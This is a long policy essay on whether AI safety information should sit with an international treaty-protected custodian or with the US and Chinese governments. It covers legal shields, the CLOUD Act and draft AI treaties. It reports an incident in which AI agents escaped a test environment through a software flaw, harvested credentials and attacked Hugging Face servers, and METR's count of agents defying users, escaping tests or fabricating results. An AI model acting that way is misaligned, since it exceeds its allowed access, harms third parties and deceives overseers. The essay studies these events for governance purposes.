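# International and treaty-protected custodians for AI safety information

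## What AI safety information is, and what can shield it from a state

AI safety information here means what companies that build advanced AI systems, and organisations that test them, know about the risks but do not publish. It includes records of models that misbehaved, results of tests for dangerous abilities, lists of security holes and internal memos on what might go wrong. Its holders are mostly private companies in the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, along with some government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

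A government with power over a holder of AI safety information can use legal force or threats to make it hand the information over. Governments often have a good reason for this compulsion, but a company that expects its candid notes to reach a prosecutor has a motive to write fewer of them and show them to nobody. One proposed solution is an international custodian, a body that would hold the information for others, beyond the reach of any one state and under rules on who may see it. A treaty, a recognised right to stay silent in court, or a seat in a neutral country could protect it. No such body exists for AI as of late 2026, though the legal tools it would need have long existed.

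### Five kinds of information

The information falls into roughly five kinds, which differ in who has them and in whom a leak would hurt.

| Kind | Who holds it | Who would want it | What disclosure can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records: logs, transcripts and timelines of an AI system doing something harmful or forbidden | The developer, sometimes the victim | Prosecutors, regulators, injured parties, safety researchers | Bring lawsuits on the developer and blame on its staff; teach others the method |
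| Dangerous-capability results: how far a model can help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Developers, AI security institutes, private testers | Military and intelligence agencies, rival developers | Show a hostile group which model is worth stealing or misusing |
| Security weaknesses: unpatched flaws in the developer's systems or in other people's software | Developers, software vendors, security firms | Intelligence agencies, criminals | Let any reader use the flaw until someone fixes it |
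| Safeguard designs: how filters, monitors and containment work | The developer and the testers who try to break them | People who want to get past them, competitors, regulators | Make evasion easier |
| Internal risk assessments: drafts, judgments, staff warnings | Managers, boards, safety teams | Courts, regulators, journalists | Create liability; expose the employees who spoke up |

A software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once the vendor has patched it, while a record of what managers knew, and when, can hurt them for as long as somebody may sue. The main worry is spies for an unpatched flaw and a subpoena for an employee's written warning. Law can stop a subpoena but does little about spies, so a custodian with excellent legal protection and mediocre computer security would be adequate for the warning but terrible for the flaw.

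Not everyone who wants the information is an adversary. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has recorded 44 incidents in which the big developers' agents (models that act on their own with software tools) defied what their users wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to have broad access to the worst cases, including the ability to run the models involved. A custodian could support this only if it shared some of what it held.

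### What one incident file contains

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the internet from 8 July through a flaw in Artifactory, an internal software server. They collected login credentials that users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, and informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

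Most of the file is raw machine output. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI let them study about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The public, by contrast, got a 37-page post-mortem from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis from the outside investigators, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

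The file also covers what staff knew and did. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using the message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. An internal team had seen the board in use a month earlier, which *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports near the top. The on-call advice and the earlier sighting would probably be more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer than all the transcripts.

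AI safety information also includes details of security weaknesses. OpenAI's report describes a flaw through which an agent could exchange a forged Artifactory access token for a valid one with administrator powers. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw on 6 July. The report also describes a specially built dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose their own credentials. Axios reported that the agents reached other companies too, including a customer of Modal Labs, and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, a finding that serves as a risk assessment of its own methods.

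All five kinds of information are therefore mixed together in one file. Hugging Face needs the steps of the intrusion, and JFrog needs the flaw. A prosecutor will look for the decision of 27 June, and safety researchers will look for the agents' reasoning. None of them needs the whole file, so a custodian's access rules would have to apply to each document separately.

OpenAI responded to outside demand by admitting a few investigators on its own terms. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI decided which dates their investigation covered and could redact any non-public information from what they published. Their private report to the company quoted over 100 passages of raw agent reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. They could not run the model that had done most of the damage. Wijk and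 colleagues found OpenAI forthcoming and stand by their conclusions, but they also write that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction. This is first-hand evidence for the worry behind the custodian proposal, that fear of the consequences of disclosure affects what investigators write even when the company cooperates.

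### How a state gets hold of it

A state's most direct route to AI safety information is an order under domestic law. On 4 August 2026 a group of states wrote to OpenAI on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Alabama and 14 other states had jointly demanded that the company preserve its documents. OpenAI meanwhile promised to share its technical report with "relevant government authorities". On 24 August Alabama announced a subpoena, an order to produce evidence.

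The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains sixteen requests. They cover every document on the intrusion, every similar incident, and the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. The only legal basis is a state consumer protection statute, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out. A single state could therefore demand nearly all the relevant records without relying on federal law. OpenAI can contest the demand, but only in American courts.

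The subpoena requires OpenAI to produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the documents are, so storing them on a server abroad does not shield them. If a document has left the company, OpenAI must describe it and state where it now is, when it left and why. OpenAI must also keep control of every relevant document, so a developer that has received such an order can no longer send its only copy to a custodian. It would have to transfer the document before anyone asks for it. Even if OpenAI claims privilege, a legal right to withhold, it must list the author, recipients, date and subject of each document it holds back.

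Some government orders for data are secret, so a custodian might never learn of one sent to its cloud company. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, lists the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act among the American routes to data held abroad, along with warrants, subpoenas and treaties. Microsoft's legal director in France, Anton Carniaux, told the French Senate in June 2025 that the company wants to inform customers of US requests but must first ask the US authorities for permission, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

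In 2016 a US appeals court held that a warrant could not make Microsoft hand over data that it kept on a server in Ireland. Congress responded in March 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, and the Supreme Court then ruled the case moot, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* recounts. The act's operative rule, reproduced in Justia's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021), requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to disclose customers' communications and records within their possession, custody or control, whether inside or outside the United States.

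The rule applies only to providers, such as remote computing services, which offer storage or processing to the public. American courts must also have jurisdiction over the provider, which is easiest to show when the company is in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) says the Act gave investigators no new power. To get the content of communications, they still need a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause. A custodian that ran its own servers in Geneva and had no American branch would probably fall outside the Act. If it rented space from an American cloud company, the US government could serve the order on that company. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reported that Carniaux, under oath, could not guarantee that French citizens' data in EU data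 centres would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he added that this had never happened.

Other governments also claim the power to compel companies to produce data stored abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice names Ireland, Norway, France and the United Kingdom among them, and says the Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires each of its more than 60 parties to have such a power over companies in its territory. A custodian's choice of cloud company therefore determines which governments can order that company to hand over data. Encryption reduces this risk, because if the custodian alone has the keys, the company can hand over only encrypted data.

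A state that cannot compel anyone who controls the data can ask for help from a state that can, through a process called mutual legal assistance. The requesting state sends its request under a treaty. The other state reviews it under its own legal standards, obtains a court order if needed, then collects the evidence and passes it on. The process can take many months. The U.S. Department of Justice notes in its guidance on the CLOUD Act that mutual legal assistance remains available alongside the Act. This route deserves more attention than it usually gets when a custodian is in a neutral country, because the host country's own authorities would collect the file.

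The remaining routes are to pressure staff or suppliers, or to bypass the law entirely. Alabama's request for the names of employees who raised concerns could pressure staff, whatever its purpose. Sanctions can cut a body off from its suppliers. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* describes an Associated Press report that Microsoft had blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor to comply with US sanctions, which Microsoft strongly denied. A state can also steal the file, which no legal shield prevents.

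### What each shield stops

A duty of confidentiality binds only the keeper of the information. If the keeper volunteers a file to anyone, the depositor can sue, but a court that wants the file was no party to the promise and in most legal systems can override it. Shielding the file from the court takes an immunity, which binds the state. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian body, uses both. Its staff are under contract to keep what they learn confidential, even after they leave, and the ICRC (2016) separately relies on agreements and laws that oblige states to leave its papers alone. A contract like the one between OpenAI and its outside investigators creates only a duty of confidentiality.

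A testimonial privilege is a right to refuse to give evidence or disclose documents in legal proceedings, such as the one lawyers have for what their clients tell them. It applies only in courts that recognise it and only to the information it covers, and it does not necessarily stop the police from entering the holder's building. It also does not protect the facts themselves. The International Criminal Court's rules, for example, give the Red Cross such a privilege but still let the court use the same evidence if it comes from an independent source.

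Immunity from legal process is wider. It protects an organisation, its property or its staff from a country's courts, so nobody can sue it, subpoena it or enforce a judgment against it there. The standard wording is in section 2 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in February 1946 (United Nations, 1946). It gives the UN and its assets immunity from "every form of legal process", wherever they are and whoever holds them, unless the UN expressly waives it in a particular case. Officials have the same immunity for what they say, write and do in their official capacity.

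A custodian most needs its archives to be inviolable, which means that no authority may search, seize or demand its documents. Section 4 of the United Nations text makes the organisation's archives inviolable "wherever located", and extends this to all documents "belonging to it or held by it". The phrase "held by it" matters because a developer's incident file would still belong to the developer after it deposited a copy, but the custodian would hold that copy, which is enough under this wording. It is less clear whether the wording covers a deposited file on a rented server, because the custodian does not own the file and arguably does not hold it either. A treaty for an AI custodian should settle that point explicitly.

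These protections do not cover the copy that the developer keeps. Alabama addressed its order to OpenAI, and an inviolable duplicate in Geneva would not have changed what OpenAI had to produce. If the developer could recall the deposited copy at will, a court might well decide that the developer still controlled that copy too. The protections work best for material that only the custodian holds, such as a report that an employee sends to it directly, an investigator's notes, or the custodian's own analysis.

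A host state grants these protections through a headquarters agreement, a treaty with an international body that has its seat there. The agreement sets out which immunities apply, to whom, and how to settle disputes. It binds no state other than the host. A data embassy is a narrower arrangement, in which an agreement protects servers in one country as if they belonged to another state's diplomatic mission. The agreement bars the host country from searching or seizing the servers, but the state that owns the data embassy can still read its own data. A custodian that used this model would therefore be exposed to that state instead of the host, unless the agreement made the custodian itself the protected party.

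### A private foundation and a treaty body

If several AI developers set up a foundation in a neutral country and deposit their incident files with it, by default the foundation can only promise to keep them confidential. The host state's neutrality concerns other states' wars and gives no special status to a private body on its territory. The foundation answers to the local courts as a company would. Local police can search it with a warrant, and the host can act on another country's request for mutual legal assistance. If the foundation opens an office in California, American courts can order it to produce what it holds.

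The ICRC shows how a private body can get stronger legal protection. Its founders set it up in Geneva in 1863 without a treaty, and it gained its protections country by country. By April 2015 it had privileges and immunities in 103 countries, through bilateral agreements or national laws, and was negotiating with thirteen more. By the ICRC's account, these usually include immunity from all forms of legal process and inviolability of documents, archives and data, often with an explicit exemption from giving evidence. Recent agreements also oblige the government to keep the ICRC reports it receives confidential and out of legal proceedings. An AI custodian would want that clause, since it would have to share some findings with governments to be useful. But states gave the ICRC these protections in view of a mandate that they had written into the Geneva Conventions, and a foundation that AI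 companies had set up and funded would have a much weaker case for them.

A body that states create by treaty usually starts with several shields. Governments have often used the 1946 Convention and the 1947 convention for the UN's specialised agencies as models when inviting a new intergovernmental organisation to set up its headquarters, according to UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988). These conventions also protect people whom a private foundation could not. Under section 22 of the 1946 Convention, outside experts on a mission for the UN have immunity for what they say and do in the course of it, and their papers are inviolable. If the three investigators had gone into OpenAI on such a mission, no state bound by the rule could have seized their notes or made them testify about what they saw.

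A treaty body's protection is also limited. The 1946 Convention covers the UN, so a new custodian would need either a place inside the UN system or a treaty of its own. The Convention binds only the states that join it, each from the day it deposits its accession. If neither the United States nor China joined a custodian's treaty, the archive might be safe in its host country while its cloud suppliers, its travelling staff and the developers themselves remained exposed.

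The organisation can also waive its own protection. The United Nations text gives the Secretary-General both the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity where that immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not prejudice the UN's interests. The Security Council decides whether to waive the Secretary-General's own immunity, and the United States and China each have a veto there. A custodian's treaty has to specify who may waive immunity and on what grounds, because a government that cannot compel the custodian can still lobby the person who decides.

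## The case for a custodian that no single state controls

A treaty to protect an archive of AI safety information would be hard to negotiate, and governments would have little reason to try if the developer's home government were a safe enough holder. The argument against relying on that government has four steps. A government that alone holds the safety information about the strongest AI systems gains power over developers, rival states and its own citizens. Developers and their staff hold back whatever they expect someone to use against them. Incidents cross borders, so other countries need warning. The holder should therefore answer to many states or to none. UN officials, scientists and policy writers made parts of this argument in 2026, but mostly to support something more modest than a protected archive.

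### Two governments and nearly all the files

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. These estimates come from the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN group of 40 experts, as summarised in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The US and Chinese governments can therefore compel the holders of most of the important files to hand them over, while other governments can only request them.

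At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that power once shifted among countries but is now moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and ...", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also warned that only two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. His main worry is the companies, so his remarks support a custodian that no single state controls only if one adds that a government able to open the companies' files and give them orders takes over some of their power.

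A state that controlled the custodian could plausibly use the information for its own ends. Its intelligence services could use a list of unpatched flaws to break into other countries' systems. Its military could learn from dangerous-capability tests what a new model can do before anyone else knows. Officials could use an embarrassing memo to pressure a developer without ever publishing it, because the company would know that they could. If nobody outside the government had the incident records, officials could also play down an accident at a company they like and exaggerate one at a company they don't, and citizens would have nothing to check the official account against.

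The worry about concentrated power is a better argument for ending a monopoly on the information than for keeping it from anyone. The home government can still demand the developer's originals, so a deposit in Geneva only gives someone else a copy too. That helps with incident records and test results, because a second holder makes them harder to bury or distort. But sharing the description of an unpatched flaw does harm, because each additional government that can read it can also use the flaw. The worry therefore supports wide access to incident records and test results, and very narrow access to unpatched flaws.

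### What developers leave out

According to Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*, the UN panel found that developers design most of the methods for testing the safety of their own models, which leaves governments dependent on what developers choose to disclose. The panel wants standardised assessments by independent third parties, and points to aviation and pharmaceuticals, where outside checks are compulsory.

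Outside testing can establish what a model is able to do, but it is much worse at revealing what the staff knew. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim may notice, and the developer can't keep the incident secret for long. When agents misbehave inside a test and someone on call decides to let it run, only the developer has a record, and no outsider could prove that part of it was missing. The case for a custodian is strongest here, because an engineer who thinks a test should have been stopped is more likely to write this down if no prosecutor can obtain the note. Alabama's demand for the names of OpenAI employees who had raised concerns shows that the worry about prosecutors is plausible.

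The clearest evidence on how much developers leave out for this reason is still the admission by Wijk and colleagues about their own drafting and redaction. But they were afraid of losing access, which immunity from courts would not prevent. A company can also fear a bad headline or an angry customer as much as a subpoena. A custodian with perfect legal protection would remove only one reason for silence, and nobody has measured how much that reason matters.

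### Countries without a subpoena

The third step has the most official support. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the world needs to cooperate because AI's risks cross borders and countries differ greatly in their ability to assess and manage them. He wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Gill cited figures from the *World Development Report 2026* showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

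According to allAfrica, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the summit that a lab should have to pay if its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that Barbados needs a way to shut off the lab's models in an emergency. Both measures would be of little use until Barbados learned that an agent was responsible, whose it was and how it got in. The developer would probably be in California, and Barbados can't subpoena a company over which its courts have no power. Mutual legal assistance is slow. An international body that already held the incident record could give Barbados this information in a day, if its rules allowed.

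A warning, however, needs only a small part of the file. The bank has to know which software to patch and what traces to look for, but it doesn't need the agents' reasoning or the names of the staff on duty. Developers could also send the warning directly, as OpenAI did when it told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software. A law requiring developers to notify affected parties abroad would produce many of these warnings without an archive. A custodian becomes useful when the developer doesn't want to admit something or doesn't know that anyone abroad is affected, or when someone has to compare incidents from several companies to see that they share a cause.

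### What the proposals would have a body hold

The proposal closest to a custodian came from scientists. In October 2026 more than 400 of them from 34 countries, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter after a run of cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. They want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default, and they want an international body to set standards for containing such models. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes their call for the body to be "mandated to record and track containment failures". Organisations would have to report these failures to it, and it would eventually make them public "for both learning and accountability purposes".

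This body would be a custodian, in the sense used here, from the time a report is made until it is published. The recommendations that dpa-AFX quotes don't cover how long that would be, who could see a report in the meantime, or whether the body would have a seat, immunity or protection for its records.

Eventual publication suits patched software flaws and attack logs, which help every defender, but not a memo in which an employee blames a colleague or herself. If she knows the memo will come out in three years, while someone can still sue, she has the same reason not to write it as she would if a subpoena were coming. The promise of accountability makes this worse. The signatories describe some of the recent incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, an article on the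 news site Lowyat.NET. They may well be right, but a company lawyer who reads that will advise reporting no more than the rules require.

The signatories would try to solve this by compelling labs to report, since they don't think voluntary commitments are enough. But the letter is not binding and gives the body no legal power over any lab, as Arab 48's Arabic-language report *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out. National governments would have to pass the reporting laws and punish companies that broke them. A government that punishes incomplete reports needs to know what a complete one would contain, so it would want to see the files too. The international body might then get little that the home government hadn't already seen.

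Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia who signed the letter, thinks the body's value lies in exchanging information and overseeing incidents. He compares it with the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns, and says that countries can cooperate on reporting without all adopting the same regulations. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, didn't sign. Arab 48, citing Reuters, reports that he regards the recent incidents as mainly engineering failures, not in themselves evidence of an existential threat to humanity. His objection weakens the case for treaty protection more than the case for a registry. People learn from engineering failures by collecting them, but if the incidents are ordinary security lapses, the ordinary rules for reporting data breaches may be enough.

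The other proposals from 2026 have less to do with custody. Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), Daniel Stauffacher of ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, proposes a binding agreement on extreme risks only, with voluntary technical cooperation beneath it and national discretion for everything else.

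| Proposal | What the body would hold | Who could see it | Seat | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Reports of containment failures | The body at first, later everyone | None in the recommendations that dpa-AFX quotes | None in the same recommendations |
| Guterres's framework, November 2026 | No archive among its six elements, which include transparency, testing and independent oversight | Other countries, for serious incidents and near misses | None among the six elements | None among the six elements |
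| Stauffacher, July 2026 | No files; common formats for incident reports, and reviews of which models the agreement covers | Not specified | Geneva, for the technical standards | None |

According to Head Topics, Gill described Guterres's framework as "not a treaty or regulation" but a structure within which countries build their own safety systems. This makes the framework easier for governments to accept, but it also means that the current version could not give anyone immunity from legal process. The summit's organisers kept military uses of AI off the agenda, although Guterres repeated his call there for a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments would most closely guard dangerous-capability results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are hard to separate from military matters, so a framework that kept to the same agenda might never receive them.

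Stauffacher uses the word "custodian" for a different job. He wants the UN's Scientific Panel to be custodian of the threshold for inclusion in the binding agreement, and to review it regularly. The agreement would cover models trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations that also show abilities well beyond earlier ones. He puts incident reporting in his voluntary layer and assigns it to the network of AI security institutes, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards. They would agree on a common form for the reports, but he does not say who would store the completed forms.

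Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for something similar, an international standards body to help set protocols for new AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his G7 counterparts discussed a technology stability board that would assess models. Such a board would almost certainly receive confidential test results and would need rules for keeping them.

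### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

An "IAEA for AI" would be more ambitious. The International Atomic Energy Agency answers jointly to its member states and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A similar agency for AI would receive declarations from developers or their governments and send people to verify them. It would learn things that a registry of reported incidents never could, including what a developer had left out. Its archive would also be more dangerous, because inspectors who check how a company protects its models learn where that protection is weak. Whether to copy the IAEA therefore depends partly on how well it has kept its own inspection findings secret.

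Scientists have suggested building up to an international body in stages. In September 2024 a group of them called on governments to set up national authorities that would respond to AI incidents at home and cooperate with one another, followed in the long term by a new international body to prevent the development of some AI models (Fortune, 2024). Under that plan, the incident files would start with national governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes further and proposes a treaty to halt dangerous advances in AI.

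Stauffacher draws on the nuclear bargain, in which states that gave up weapons were promised help with peaceful technology, and doubts that a binding AI agreement can work without something similar. He notes that 118 countries belong to none of the main international AI governance initiatives. He thinks many of them will refuse rules on extreme risks if the countries that have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it. This creates a problem for a custodian, because governments that joined to gain access to AI would probably expect access to the archive as well, and a careful custodian should not hand out a file on how a model helped with a cyberattack as a benefit of membership.

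His preferred institutional model is banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, states agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure could bring down the global system, but each state kept supervising its own banks. In a similar arrangement for AI, the standards would be international and the confidential files would presumably stay with national supervisors. This might well be the easiest of these designs to negotiate, but it would not create a custodian that no single state controls.

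### Answering to many states, or to none

A custodian that answers to many states is very different from one that answers to none. When many states share control, those on the governing board can demand reports, appoint staff and cut the budget. No single member can order the custodian to hand over a file, but any member could leak one. Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. That breadth also gives a developer reason not to share its security weaknesses with the UN.

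A custodian that answers to no state, as is largely true of the ICRC, avoids having dozens of governments entitled to ask it questions. But protection is difficult to obtain, because states must agree to leave alone an organisation they don't direct. Outsiders also couldn't easily correct it if it withheld a warning it should have passed on. This still looks like the better design for security weaknesses and candid staff accounts, which few people need to see, while a body with many member states makes more sense for incident records that other countries need as a warning. The two could exist side by side, though that would mean negotiating two sets of protections.

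All the proposals in the table lean towards involving many states, and none is modelled on the Red Cross. The nearest connection is that the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, the umbrella organisation for national societies and a separate body from the ICRC, helped to launch a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva in July 2026. Stauffacher names Geneva because standards bodies already work there, and does not claim that Swiss law would protect anything. He also notes that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 because the computing capacity there supported one side's military operations, and that banking and payments failed in neighbouring countries that were not fighting. Anyone choosing a seat should consider this risk, because a custodian that rented space in such a data centre could lose its archive in a war it had no part in.

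The summit's hosts issued a political appeal with no fixed financial commitments, and the Berliner Zeitung report *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Gill, who helped to organise the summit, and Renata Dwan have pointed out that neither the United States nor China backed earlier central initiatives on AI safety. Without the two countries, a custodian could still collect reports from victims, outside researchers and developers elsewhere. It would receive files from the companies that build most of the leading models only if those companies chose to send them and their governments allowed it.

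## The case for keeping the information with the great powers

An international custodian would need the United States and China to let their developers hand over files, and there are good reasons to think neither would. AI safety information bears on national security, and a state that can't see what the custodian holds will suspect that its rival can. No arrangement works if either power stays out. Proponents conclude that the two governments must hold the information themselves, separately or jointly. Some of the people who most want strict international control of AI have drafted a treaty on much the same assumptions, so the argument is more than a pretext for secrecy.

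### Why neither power would trust an outside holder

Test results showing how far an American model can help with a cyberattack would also show Beijing what American hackers may soon be able to do. A report on how AI agents escaped from a lab is useful to anyone who plans to steal from it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prepared the AI talks with China, said on 20 November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An official who believes that will want to treat such test results and reports like weapons data.

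American law already lets the government control some privately produced information. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about building atomic weapons secret by default, even when a private company produces it, though whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. They also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets government agencies forbid inventors from publishing or even using their own inventions. If Congress wrote a similar rule for dangerous-capability results, a developer that sent them to a custodian in Geneva could be breaking the law. The US government has already restricted testing by UK AISI, even though the UK is a close ally.

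This reasoning is strong for capability results, unpatched flaws and safeguard designs, but weak for old attack logs, staff memos and most other files that a prosecutor or a safety researcher would want.

The argument from mutual suspicion holds even if nobody misbehaves. Suppose a body in Geneva held test results from American and Chinese developers. Washington couldn't read the Chinese files, and it couldn't rule out that a staff member was copying the American ones for Beijing. Assurances from the director wouldn't help much, because a director who had missed a spy would give the same assurances. Beijing would have the same worry about American spies. Each government would then ask for its own people inside or its own copy of everything, and neither could let the other have this alone. Iran's distrust of the IAEA shows that a state can come to believe an international inspectorate is passing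 information to its enemies.

Such suspicion is easy to believe in late 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders met on 19 November, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal with an alleged Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry had called the spying accusations "groundless", according to the newspaper's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and Nvidia had said that its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets. Whether or not the accusations are true, governments in this mood would scrutinise every archivist a custodian hired.

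The claim that nothing works without both powers is strongest for a halt to AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A halt therefore fails without China. An archive could still operate, though it would hold fewer files.

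### A treaty built around two vetoes

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI until someone knows how to do it safely. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to report it in advance and get permission. Governments would also have to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

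An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could add others. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work. The council would appoint the technical body's director, set its budget and pay for it. In an emergency, the director could change some limits alone for up to thirty days.

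Under Article IV, a government would have to report all the training code and data for each run that needs permission. It would also have to give the technical body's staff supervised access, with logs of who looked at what and protection against copying. An American and a Chinese inspector would go to the training site, check that the code used only approved methods, and give written permission. Either could refuse. They could not take data or storage devices out of the building.

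The same article also lets the technical body ask for copies of the model during and after training, so it could hold models as well as inspect them. It must share information about declared runs with both the United States and China, but Scher and colleagues don't specify whether that information includes the model copies. If it does, the ban on removing data would protect much less than it seems to, because each power could get from the technical body the data its inspector wasn't allowed to remove.

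Supporters of this structure argue mainly that the two powers lead in AI and that no agreement will last unless each can check the other to its own satisfaction. They want each government to keep gathering its own intelligence, with only a few functions in the common body. They also think a council with few members can react faster. Their models include the American–Soviet arms treaties, under which each side inspected the other without an independent body in between. Under the 1991 START treaty, for example, the two sides shared almost all the flight data their missiles transmitted during tests, and exchanged the locations of their declared weapons under a classified agreement.

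START is good evidence that rivals will show each other secrets they would hide from everyone else, but the precedent only partly applies to AI. Governments owned the missiles and the data about them, while companies own most AI incident files and can decide what to write down. Also, anyone who reads the description of an unpatched software flaw can use it the same day without starting a war.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggests that two-power control isn't necessary even for a complete halt. The draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book that argues that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. It shares much of its wording with the MIRI agreement but differs greatly on who would govern and who would have access to the information.

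| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | United States and China at first | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones |
| How it decides | Consensus, with a veto for each member over the technical body | Majority vote on most matters |
| Who permits a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | An American and a Chinese inspector, in writing | The new agency; 30 days without an answer counts as permission unless it asks for more time |
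| Who learns about a declared run | The technical body, the United States and China | The agency; if it finds a violation, all parties get enough information to judge |
| Who pays | Council members | All parties, on a scale based on UN contributions |

Both drafts seek the same ban and set the same limits for training, so the two-power version rests mainly on a guess about what Washington and Beijing would sign. The guess could be right, but neither draft is evidence of what the two governments would accept, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't exist.

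### What it means for everyone else

A French company that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^23 operations would have to admit an American and a Chinese inspector and let them check its code. Both governments would receive information about the run, but Article IV gives France no matching right to information about American or Chinese runs. The council could invite countries of its choosing to its discussions and give them the sensitive information they needed to take part, but they would have no vote. A country that stayed out of the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips.

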